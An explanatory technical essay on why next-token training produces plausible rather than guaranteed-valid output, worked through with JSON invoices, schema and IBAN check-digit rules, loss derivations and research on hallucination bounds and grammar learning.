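# Why next-token training produces plausible rather than verified output, and what follows for formats with strict validity rules

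## Language models, formal formats and what counts as valid

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. After training on a very large collection of writing, it can continue a letter, answer a question or write a program. Its output often goes straight into other software without a person reading it first. That software needs text in a formal format, which is one with exact rules, such as a programming language or JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a common notation for structured data. A program can check whether text follows these rules. Predicting whether a model's output will pass the check is harder, and starts with understanding how models produce text.

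### From scores to text

A language model processes text as tokens. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or whitespace, and that the model receives each one only as an ID number. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Tokens may not match the units of a format. For example, a single token may contain a closing quote, a bracket and a comma.

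Given the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, the next-token distribution:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which is usually set to 1. Suppose a model has written `{"amount": 40` and its vocabulary holds only three tokens, with scores of 5 for `}`, 3 for `,` and −2 for `)`. With τ = 1, their probabilities are 0.880, 0.119 and 0.0008. A brace or a comma can continue this JSON text and a parenthesis cannot, but the parenthesis still has a nonzero probability.

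*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) points out that a softmax output can equal zero only if the score is minus infinity. Any token with a finite score therefore keeps some probability, even if it would break a format's rules. (Computer rounding can turn a tiny probability into zero, but this has nothing to do with those rules.) Constrained decoding rules out forbidden tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity at each step.

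The probability of a whole string is the product of the next-token probabilities along it, with a special end symbol as the last factor:

p(y₁ … yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". Cotterell and colleagues show that a softmax model whose internal representations stay within bounds gives the end symbol more than some fixed positive probability at every step, so generation eventually stops. This includes steps at which a bracket is still open, so the model can end the output there and leave it invalid in a formal format.

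To generate text, a program starts from the empty string or a user's prompt, picks a token from the next-token distribution, appends it and repeats. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes doing this by sampling, where each token's chance of selection equals its probability. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature τ brings sampling closer to greedy choice, because softmax shifts probability toward the token with the top score, which gets all of it as τ approaches zero. At τ = 0.5, the probability of the brace in the example rises to 0.982 and that of the parenthesis drops below one in a million.

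Greedy choice would never write the parenthesis here, but it would write it every time in a context where the parenthesis had the top score, even if it was invalid there. It removes randomness without correcting errors in the model's scores. Greedy choice can also miss the most probable string. If token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation of A has probability 0.5 and that of B has 0.9, greedy choice produces a string with probability 0.30 when one with probability 0.36 is available.

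### How a model learns its probabilities

Next-token training fits a model's probabilities to existing text, which also provides the correct answers. In Sebastian Raschka's example, the training program takes the first four tokens of a five-token chunk as inputs and the last four as targets. This gives four exercises in predicting a token from the tokens before it. A "causal mask" hides the later tokens from the model during training; it is unrelated to the masking of invalid tokens in constrained decoding.

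The score for the exercises is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually occur:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of targets. A probability of 0.5 for the observed token adds about 0.693 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.605. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to lower the average. This is the same as looking for the parameters that make the whole training text most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. The objective is the same for formal text. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a paper on language models and formal grammars, also trains by maximum likelihood. The formula uses only the probabilities of the observed tokens and does not include whether a parser would accept the text. How this affects the probability of invalid strings requires a separate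 derivation.

A base model has been trained only on next-token prediction over a large corpus. Sebastian Raschka notes that this stage provides no direct labels for factual correctness, helpfulness or instruction following. All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning on chosen examples keeps the same loss, though it may be computed only on the tokens of the reply. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole outputs, which a person, another model or a program scores, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The assistants people use have normally had both kinds of post-training. A claim about next-token training therefore covers all of a base model's training but only part of an assistant's, even though the assistant still produces its output one token at a time from a softmax.

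### Plausible, valid and correct

Take a short invoice in JSON:

```json
{
  "supplier": "S-1042",
  "iban": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "items": [
    {"name": "paper", "amount": 40.00},
    {"name": "toner", "amount": 85.00}
  ],
  "total": 125.00
}
```

An output is plausible if a model fitted to real text gives it non-negligible probability. It is valid if it satisfies a stated set of rules that a checker, a program such as a parser or compiler, can test. It is correct if it is valid and matches the facts, the source document or what the user wanted.

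An invoice can easily have some of these properties without the others. Adding a comma after the toner line, before the closing square bracket, makes the invoice invalid JSON, but it remains plausible because programmers often write such commas in languages that permit them. Adding forty blank lines between the fields leaves it valid, although hardly anyone would write it that way. Swapping the amounts for paper and toner makes the invoice wrong, though it is still plausible and valid.

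A format can have several layers of rules, so validity can also be more or less strict. Each edit in the table breaks the rule in its own row but none of the rules in the rows above.

| Rule | An edit that breaks it | What the checker needs besides the file |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar: brackets and quotes match | Delete the last `}` | The grammar |
| Schema: required fields and types | Write the total as `"125 euros"` | The schema |
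| Arithmetic: the total equals the sum of the items | Change the total to 135.00 | A formula |
| Computed rule: the account number has a valid check value | Change the last digit of the IBAN | The check procedure |
| Outside reference: the supplier code exists | Replace `S-1042` with an unregistered code | Access to the registry |
| Correctness: the amounts match the source document | Swap the two amounts | The source document |

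The JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), allows six structural characters (square and curly brackets, colon and comma), strings, numbers, and the lowercase words `true`, `false` and `null`. It excludes some things that people often write, such as the number `07` or a raw line break inside a string. Software that produces JSON, including a language model, must follow the grammar strictly, but parsers may accept extensions. The trailing comma is a common one, according to the parser tests at seriot.ch (2016). The same file can therefore pass one parser and fail another, so whether it is valid depends on which rules are applied. The grammar also allows some files that it arguably should not. An invoice with two `total` fields satisfies it, but Bray warns that receiving software then behaves unpredictably. Many parsers report only the last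 value, while others report an error or return both.

A **schema** describes the fields, types and allowed values of a data object. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)'s August 2026 draft of *JSON Schema* treats a schema as describing a set of JSON values. The validator accepts values inside the set and rejects those outside it. Under the IETF's May 2026 draft, a validation keyword may accept or reject an input based only on that input and the schema, and queries to outside data belong to a separate scheme. The standard keywords can require `total` to be a number, but none can check that it equals the sum of a list.

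**Arithmetic.** Sums therefore need their own rules, and electronic invoicing has them. OpenPeppol, the association behind a network for exchanging business documents, publishes the formulas in its *Peppol International (PINT) model for Billing*. The total without tax must equal the sum of the line amounts, minus allowances, plus charges. The amount due is the total with tax, minus what the buyer has already paid, plus any rounding. OpenPeppol's *BR-CO-10* requires the stated sum of the lines to equal their actual sum and flags a violation as "fatal". Its *Rules for Peppol BIS 3.0 Billing* (2026), a file that validation software runs directly, also flags a wrong amount on a single line as "fatal", but tolerates a difference of 0.02.

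**Computed rule.** The account number in the example is an IBAN, an international bank account number, and its third and fourth characters are check digits. ISO's *Financial services — International bank account number (IBAN)* (2020) gives the test. The checker moves the first four characters to the end, replaces letters with numbers (D becomes 13, E becomes 14) and divides by 97. The number is valid if the remainder is 1. The invoice's IBAN becomes 370400440532013000131489, which leaves a remainder of 1. Changing the last digit of the account from 0 to 1 gives a remainder of 28, so the altered number is invalid, but a reader couldn't tell without doing the division.

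An IBAN can pass its checksum even if the account does not exist. Under ISO's rules, only the bank that services an account may generate its IBAN, but anyone can do the calculation and invent a number that passes. To confirm that the account exists, the checker has to consult a source outside the file. The European Union runs an online service for checking VAT numbers this way. Some checks skip the lookup. For example, when an invoice states its VAT in a second currency, OpenPeppol does not validate the conversion because the exchange rate is not in the file.

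**Correctness.** If the two amounts are swapped, the brackets still match, the types are right, the total is 125.00 and the supplier exists. Someone has to compare the invoice with the original order or receipt to find the mistake, because format checkers don't have access to that document.

### Regular and context-free grammars

A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines which strings belong to a format. A regular grammar describes strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize as it reads from left to right, such as a number with an optional minus sign. Nested brackets of unlimited depth need a more powerful grammar. To accept n opening brackets followed by exactly n closing ones, a machine has to keep track of n, and n can be larger than any fixed number of states. A context-free grammar can describe these strings with two rules, which Cotterell and colleagues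 write as X → aXb and X → ε, where ε is the empty string. If "a" is an opening bracket and "b" a closing one, applying the first rule twice and then the second gives aabb, two opening brackets followed by two closing ones. The matching machine has a stack, a memory that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses the latest entry at each closing one. When there are several kinds of bracket, the stack also records the kind, so `[{]}` fails even though the counts are equal.

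Bray's specification lets a parser limit the depth of nesting, and with a fixed limit a finite, though large, number of states is enough. Cotterell and colleagues cite findings that people rarely nest clauses more than three deep in natural language. The small invoice already has three levels, with an object inside a list inside an object.

Some schema rules go beyond context-free grammars. A post at JSON Schema (2025) by .txt, a software company that sells tools for structured output, classes type checks and lists of allowed values as regular and the nesting of JSON as context-free. It calls the rule that all elements of a list must differ "context-sensitive", because a checker has to remember every earlier element.

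### Why one character can spoil a file

A reader can still understand "the totl is 125 euros" despite the typo. But if the quotation mark after `paper` is missing from the invoice, a standard parser reads `paper, ` (comma and space included) as the name of the item, reaches the bare word `amount` where only a comma or a closing brace is allowed, and stops with an error. It passes on none of the data, even though the supplier code, the account number and the total were all intact. The parser accepts or rejects the text as a whole, and how it reads each character depends on the characters before it, so one small error can make the whole invoice unusable. The .txt post at JSON Schema warns that one missing brace can halt an entire data pipeline. Tolerant parsers can repair such errors, but they have to guess what was intended, and in a payment system it may well be better to reject an invoice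 than to guess its contents.

The thesis to test is that next-token training makes output resemble what people write, which is often valid, but never checks whether the output is valid, so some plausible output will break the rules. If this is true, a format with strict rules needs a check outside that training, either when each token is chosen, in the reward for later training, or on the finished text.

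## What the training loss rewards and what it barely penalizes

Cross-entropy loss scores only the observed tokens, but it still penalizes invalid strings indirectly. A model's probabilities sum to one, so any probability it gives to invalid strings is taken from valid ones. This penalty is very small compared with the rest of the loss.

### The cost of invalid output

Write p(x) for the probability of a document x in the source of the training text, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The average loss on a whole document splits into two parts:

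H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model's expected loss can be lower. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), is the extra loss from the mismatch between the model's distribution q and the data distribution p, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Both are measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. As *Unraveling Syntax* notes, lowering the loss is the same as lowering the divergence, because the entropy does not depend on the model.

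Now suppose that every document in the data is valid, and that a model matches the data perfectly except for a share ε of its probability, which lies on invalid strings. For each valid document, q(x) = (1 − ε) p(x). The ratio p(x)/q(x) is then the same for every document that occurs, and the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(1/(1 − ε)) = −ln(1 − ε)

Invalid strings drop out of the sum because p(x) is zero for them. They affect the loss only through the total probability the model assigns to them, so a missing bracket raises the loss as much as pages of gibberish with the same probability. The table compares this increase with the loss on a 500-token document at 0.5 nats per token, or 250 nats.

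| Share of output that is invalid | Extra loss per document (nats) | Compared with 250 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.04% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.28% |
| 99% | 4.605 | 1.8% |

A company would notice if it had to throw away one invoice in ten, but that failure rate raises the loss by only 0.04%, whereas it would cut a reward from a checker by a tenth. Small gains elsewhere can outweigh this rise in the loss. A change that improved the prediction of names and wording by 0.001 nats per token would reduce the loss by 0.5 nats per document, enough to lower the overall loss even if the change made 39% of a previously flawless model's output invalid.

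Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, provide a real example. A tokenizer always cuts a given string the same way, but other cuts spell the same characters. The word `the` is normally one token, but a model could also write it as `t` followed by `he`. These alternative cuts never occur in the training data, however large the corpus, yet softmax models give all of them some probability, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. They also prove a general form of the result above. If the data contain no forbidden strings, then setting the probability of those strings to zero and rescaling the rest lowers any model's KL divergence by exactly −log Z, where Z is the share of the model's original probability on permitted strings.

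For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tested on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the deletion lowered the loss from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per string, a drop of less than 1%. That 1.4-bit difference corresponds to a Z of about 0.38. By that estimate, roughly 62% of the strings the model would generate contain at least one cut that its tokenizer would never make. The figure is rough because the test for forbidden cuts is occasionally wrong. These cuts don't affect readers, who see the same characters, but they break a rule that the training data always follow. A model can break that rule in most of its outputs while adding less than 1% to its loss.

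Larger models waste less probability in this way, but the reduction is roughly in proportion to their lower total loss. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that masking impossible next tokens lowered the loss of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model by 0.00029 nats per byte, or 0.028% of its total, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version by 0.00021 nats per byte, or 0.026%.

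### What one training step changes

Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the model, and moves each number a little in the opposite direction. For the score zᵢ of token i at one position, the gradient is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − oᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability, and oᵢ is 1 for the token that comes next in the training text and 0 for all others. After `{"amount": 40`, the model in the earlier example gave a closing brace a probability of 0.880, a comma 0.119 and a closing parenthesis 0.0008. If the training text continues with the brace, the three gradients are −0.120, 0.119 and 0.0008. The update raises the brace's score and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so it pushes the valid comma down about 150 times as strongly as the invalid parenthesis.

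A single example therefore doesn't distinguish an invalid token from a valid one that the writer happened not to use. Many examples do, up to a point, because a comma follows the number in other documents, and those examples raise its score. Averaged over all examples with the same context, the gradient on a token's score is its predicted probability minus its actual frequency, so the comma's probability settles at its frequency. The parenthesis never occurs, so its score only falls, but the gradient equals its predicted probability and shrinks as that probability falls. If its score could move independently, at a learning rate of 1, halving its probability from 0.0008 would take about 1,250 updates, and halving it again would take another 2,500.

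Real networks learn faster than this because scores share parameters, so what a model learns about brackets in one context carries over to others. Still, the push depends only on how often a token occurs. A misplaced bracket and a valid product name that nobody has typed yet both have a frequency of zero.

Under cross-entropy, competing tokens lose probability only because the softmax probabilities must sum to one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which often penalizes bad choices explicitly. *EMO* (2023) describes the cross-entropy gradient as favoring recall (covering what people write) over precision (giving low probability to what they would not write).

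The KL divergence is asymmetric in the same direction. If the model gives zero probability to one document in the data, its loss is infinite, whereas putting half its probability on invalid strings adds 0.693 nats. Cotterell and colleagues note that a model must therefore put some probability on every training sample. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that the need to cover all training documents forces a model to "fill in the gaps" between them. This seems too strong, since a model that memorized the training documents and produced nothing else would cover them all without filling any gaps. A model fills the gaps because its limited size forces it to generalize, which is also how it can write a valid invoice that nobody has written before.

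### Fine-tuning on good examples

A developer can run a checker over a set of examples, discard the ones that fail and fine-tune a model on the rest. This changes which tokens the model learns from, but the loss and its gradient are still computed the same way. The cleaned data also contain no invalid output marked as invalid.

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, constructed a case in which minimizing the training loss selects a model that gives an invalid answer a quarter of the time. Every question has three possible answers, of which a checker accepts 1 and 2 and rejects 3. The person who writes the examples picks 1 or 2 by a coin flip. Training can select a model that does the same, or one from a family of models that each favor one acceptable answer per question. A model in this family gives its favored answer a probability of 5/8, the other acceptable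 answer 1/8 and the rejected answer 1/4. If each question appears only once, some model in the family favors exactly the answers in the training set. Training selects that model because its loss is 0.47 nats per question, against 0.69 for the coin-flipping model. More examples do not help if they only add new questions.

Their remedy adds a penalty on the entropy of each next-token distribution, which concentrates probability on fewer tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of a small Qwen2.5 model from 49.1% to 58.2%. On short Python tasks, the score rose from 52.7% to 57.1% at the best setting, but most of that gain disappeared when the penalty was too strong. These tests measure correct answers rather than valid formats, and the penalty doesn't use a checker. Still, they show that two models trained on the same good examples can differ considerably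 in how often they pass a check.

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on school science questions paired with correct answers. The correct answers became more likely, but the likelihood of the most plausible wrong answers barely fell, and accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. They then trained a second copy on wrong answers and ranked the options by the ratio of the two copies' likelihoods, which raised accuracy to 81%. Plausible wrong answers, such as "salt water" as an example of a compound, helped more than irrelevant ones. The method only ranks given options and cannot easily generate text, so it is more useful for measuring what training on correct answers misses than for fixing it.

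*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximum likelihood works with a reasonable number of examples if the behavior of whoever wrote them belongs to a small, known class. It can fail if only the rule for correct answers is simple. JSON looks like this harder case. Its grammar fits on a page, but it would take much more space to describe the habits of everyone who writes JSON, down to field names and spacing, and next-token training teaches a model to imitate those habits. The paper also gives a different learning method that needs only the rule to be simple.

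### Coverage and validity as separate goals

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this conflict. It defines two measures of a model: coverage, which is related to the probability the model gives to future examples from the true source, and validity, the probability that the model's own output satisfies the rules. Maximum likelihood training optimizes only for coverage, and it can sacrifice validity when no model in the class available to training matches the true source.

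In the paper's simplest example, the data are spread evenly over an irregular valid region of the plane, but the model can only spread its probability evenly over an axis-aligned rectangle. The maximum-likelihood choice is the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, and most of that rectangle may be invalid. Suppose the valid region is two unit squares in opposite corners of a ten-by-ten square. The model then covers the whole ten-by-ten square, and 98% of its output is invalid. If it covered only one of the unit squares, all its output would be valid, but it would never produce the half of the data that lies in the other.

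Their other example is LaTeX, a typesetting language in which every opening brace needs a closing one. An n-gram model predicts each character from the n characters before it, so it cannot keep track of a brace that opened earlier than that. If it is fitted by likelihood, it will leave some braces unmatched, as in `{2+{x-y}`. A different n-gram model could avoid this by never nesting braces and always closing a brace within n characters. It would miss the longer or nested formulas in the data, but someone who needs formulas that compile might prefer it. Training with ordinary cross-entropy would not produce this model, because a single nested formula in the training text would make its loss infinite. Hanneke and colleagues therefore cap the loss on any one example at M.

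The learning program also has access to a validity oracle, which checks whether any given string is valid. For formulas, the LaTeX compiler can serve as the oracle. The program draws examples from the data and may also submit its own strings to the oracle. It must return a model that produces invalid output with probability at most ε₂ and whose loss is within ε₁ of that of the best fully valid model in the class.

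The number of oracle queries depends on what the learner may return. A proper learner has to return a model from the original class, which can take impractically many queries. Suppose the data consist only of the number 0. Each model in the class outputs 0 half the time and its own nonzero number the other half, and only one of those nonzero numbers, i*, is valid. The data contain no hint about i*, so the learner has to query numbers one after another until it finds i*. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for boxes in d dimensions, the general version of rectangles, the number of queries can grow exponentially with d. This holds even with unlimited data and computing time, and even if a quarter of the output may be invalid.

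An improper learner may return something outside the class. In the example with numbers, it can return a model that always outputs 0, which is valid and fits the data perfectly. The general algorithm works in rounds:

1. Find the model with the lowest loss on the data among those that give zero probability to every string known to be invalid.
2. Generate outputs from this model and query the oracle about each one.
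3. If all of them are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list and start another round.
4. If no model has passed after R rounds, pick the model from one round at random and filter its output. Keep a string if the model from at least one later round could also produce it, and otherwise output a fixed string that is known to be valid.

The filter works because later models avoid every invalid string found so far, so an invalid string that is at all common in the chosen model's output is unlikely to get through. The filter also removes little of the data, because a string from the data fails only if the chosen round is the last one whose model covers it, which is true of at most one of the R rounds. The number of queries grows in proportion to M² log|Q| / (ε₁²ε₂), where |Q| is the number of models in the class, so the growth is polynomial in these quantities rather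 than exponential.

Nobody could run this algorithm on a language model as it stands, because a softmax model never gives a string exactly zero probability and each round would need a new training run. But the result shows that checking a model's own output can supply information that valid examples lack, and that filtering can take far less work than finding a single model that needs no filter.

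### Whether a good enough model would make no errors

The loss does reward validity if the source of the data produces only valid documents. The KL divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the best possible model under cross-entropy reproduces that source exactly and never produces an invalid document either. The case for an outside check must therefore rest on finite data, limited models and invalid training text.

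Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, study the problem of Hanneke and colleagues, but assume that the class of models, Q, contains the true source. If all the data are valid, plain loss minimization then brings the invalid share below ε once the number of documents reaches the order of log|Q|/ε, with no queries to an oracle. This works because small losses add up over a corpus. A model that puts 1% of its probability on invalid strings, and is otherwise perfect, has only about 0.01 nats of extra loss per document. But after 1,000 valid documents, it gives the data only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, times the probability that the true source gives them.

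For large models the guarantee is weak, because log|Q| grows with the number of parameters. With a billion parameters of 32 bits each, log|Q| is about 22 billion, and guaranteeing an invalid share of at most 1% would take about 2 trillion documents, ignoring constants. This is an upper bound, so actual training may need far fewer. Rittler and Chaudhuri also prove a lower bound. In some cases, a proper learner with no more than 1/(8ε) documents exceeds the permitted invalid share, ε, at least a quarter of the time. If the permitted share is one in a million, 1/(8ε) is 125,000 documents, and a rare format may not have that many.

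*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives probably the best argument against the need for an outside check, and it does not assume that the class contains the true source. Cao and Vempala prove that if a checker that reads k tokens at a time flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin α, then making the flagged continuations less likely lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by that much, the model's output must already pass the checker about as often as real text does, even though nobody ran the checker during training.

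The theorem covers all checkers up to a given size, but it applies only to recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a working memory. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. For a margin of 10% and a window of 500 tokens, the guaranteed improvement is 0.000005 nats per token, so training would have to come extremely close to that minimum. The bound on the networks' computing time grows at least exponentially with the window length.

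Some valid text is also easy to write and check but hard to complete. Cao and Vempala use the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce any number of correct lines like this by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and a checker can verify an answer by multiplication. A model that starts from the prompt has to factor the number, which computer scientists generally assume to be infeasible for the product of two large random primes. The program makes no errors, but a model of practical size cannot match its accuracy when the numbers are large enough.

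If the training text contains errors, even the ideal model makes them. If 2% of the JSON documents in a corpus have faults such as a trailing comma, the best model under cross-entropy writes faulty documents 2% of the time. An otherwise identical model that did so only 0.1% of the time would have a higher loss, by 0.02 ln(0.02/0.001) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.999), or about 0.041 nats per document. In this case the loss rewards invalid output, and a larger model or more data from the same source would only bring the error rate closer to 2%.

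## Which format rules a model can learn from examples

Some format rules are much easier to learn from valid examples than others. A model trained on millions of invoices will probably match its brackets, but it may still get check digits wrong or invent supplier codes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain such differences by connecting the task of generating valid text with the task of recognizing it.

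### Generating and recognizing valid text

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings V and errors E, and assume that all the training text is valid. They then define a classification problem, Is-It-Valid. Half of its test cases are valid strings drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can act as the classifier by labeling a string valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. They call the share of wrong labels err_iiv.

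For any base model, the share of its output that is invalid, err, satisfies

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when invalid strings far outnumber valid ones. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings it labels valid and the share of the training text that those strings make up.

The bound follows from adding up the two kinds of wrong label:

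1. Each error that the model labels valid has a probability above 1/|E|. If such strings make up 30% of all errors, the model must generate them more than 30% of the time.
2. Valid strings that the model labels invalid lie outside A. Their share of the training text is at most δ plus the probability that the model gives to everything outside A. That probability covers errors and at most |V| valid strings, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|.

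The two rates sum to 2·err_iiv, and together they cannot exceed err + |V|/|E| + δ.

The bound is only useful if δ is small, and next-token training tends to make it small. Suppose A contains 80% of the training text but the model gives it a probability of only 70%. Raising the probability of every string in A by the same factor, and rescaling the rest, would lower the cross-entropy loss. This adjustment uses only the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require knowing which strings are valid. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute value of the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. If a model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, δ should therefore be near zero once training reaches a minimum of the loss. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and a small δ is a weak form of it. In OpenAI's measurements, its 2023 model GPT-4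 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

The bound also depends on the choice of E. It is informative when the errors in E resemble valid text. If E is mostly gibberish, almost any model can recognize the errors, so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound is worthless.

### A worked example with check digits

The check digits of an IBAN can take 97 values, of which one is right for a given account. Take K account numbers and write each with all 97 values, which gives K valid strings and 96K errors. A model that cannot tell the values apart gives every string the same probability, 1/(97K). This is below the threshold of 1/(96K), so the model labels every string invalid. It is wrong about all the valid strings and right about all the errors, so err_iiv is 1/2. No string exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is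 then

err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/96 − 0 = 1 − 1/96 ≈ 0.9896

The true error rate is 96/97, or about 0.9897. Kalai and colleagues also give a lower bound for questions with exactly one right answer among C choices: err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt, where opt is the lowest misclassification rate any model in the available class can reach. With C = 97 and opt = 1/2, the bound is exactly 96/97.

Suppose a model gives the right check value a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the 96 wrong ones. It classifies every string correctly, because only the valid strings exceed the threshold, but half its output is invalid. With err_iiv at 0, the bound falls below zero and sets no minimum error rate. But δ is now 1/2, which means training has not reached a minimum of the loss. More training should remove the mismatch, since raising the probability of the strings above the threshold lowers the loss.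 This suggests that the errors left in a well-trained base model are mostly ones it cannot distinguish from valid text.

### Patterns, weak models and arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues give spelling as an example of a pattern that models learn well. Models probably also learn to match quotes and brackets well, at least at the nesting depths common in real files.

Other rules have a clear pattern that a particular model represents poorly. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it, cannot distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "She lost it and was completely out of". Its prediction depends only on "out of", which is the same when the sentence starts with "He". If both sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it learns from. The n-gram models of Hanneke and colleagues leave LaTeX braces unmatched for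 the same reason.

Modern models can use much more of the preceding text, but they have had trouble counting. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Part of the difficulty is that a tokenizer may cut the word into pieces such as `D`, `EEP`, `SEE` and `K`, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and correctly counted one D. Check digits may be similar. They look random to a model that has to produce them immediately, but a model that writes out the division by 97 could get them right.

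Counting brackets was also hard for earlier models. *Guiding Large Language Models to Generate Computer-Parsable Content* (2024) tested them on strings of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing ones. The error rate passed 50% at a length of 14 for the smallest GPT-2 and at 194 for a Gemma model with almost 8 billion parameters. These lengths are a poor guide to current models, but they show that the limit was higher for the larger model and did not disappear. *Unraveling Syntax* found a similar limit in small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Trained on nested parentheses, they reached a very low loss and handled shallow nesting but had difficulty when they still had many levels to complete.

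Supplier codes and rare names are different because they have no pattern to learn. A model can write the right code only if the code was in its training data or is in the prompt. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. They build on Alan Turing's estimate that the probability of the next observation being new is about equal to the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

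With N training examples and at least m wrong answers to each question, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of eight-digit company registration numbers, and 20% of them are the only mention of that company's number. The term 2/m is negligible and the term with N is about 0.015, so a calibrated model gets at least 18.5% of the numbers wrong when questions follow the same distribution as the corpus. With only one million statements, the term with N rises to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. The bound is nearly tight for large N, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

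*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a version of this result that did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) studies the result empirically. It uses the singleton rate instead of err_iiv, on the grounds that developers can observe the singleton rate directly and change it through the training data. That makes the singleton rate more practical for registry codes and invented package names.

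These bounds apply to any probability distribution fitted to text, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time, so a model that produced an entire invoice in one step would be subject to them too. Kalai and colleagues argue that, from a statistical point of view, generating text word by word matters no more for a model than it does for a human speaker. Their argument leaves out the computational difficulty of completing a given beginning, such as Cao and Vempala's factoring prompt.

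Kalai and colleagues call such errors inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. It would match the distribution of human text poorly, so its δ would be large and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. Post-training can move a model in this direction because the model no longer has to match that distribution.

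### Experiments with invented grammars

Researchers can test how well models learn nested patterns by inventing a language whose rules they know completely. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built context-free grammars in which each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols of the next level down. The hardest grammar produces strings of a few hundred characters, using only three different characters. Short stretches of text are ambiguous, so checking a string requires comparing many ways of grouping its parts. They estimate that the language contains more than 10⁸⁰ strings. There are more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible strings of similar length, so a randomly chosen one would almost never be valid.

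In one experiment, models the size of the smallest GPT-2 trained on 4.9 billion tokens of sample strings from a grammar, then completed new strings from the first 50 characters. Most completions followed the grammar exactly, and they were too varied to come from a small memorized set. The models also represented the grammar internally. In one version of the experiment, a simple linear formula applied to the last layer recovered the grammar's hidden symbols above each character with 93% to 100% accuracy, although the training text never showed those symbols. The same kind of formula reached 45% to 71% on an untrained network.

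The models had more trouble with faulty input. After Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced characters in 15% of the positions of a prefix, only about 30% of completions were valid continuations of the original prefix. Models trained on data with deliberate errors reached between 60% and 82% at a low temperature, depending on the kind of error. At temperature 1, these models mostly continued correct prefixes correctly but made further mistakes after faulty ones. Without any prefix, they produced faulty strings about as often as the training data contained them, as expected from training with cross-entropy loss.

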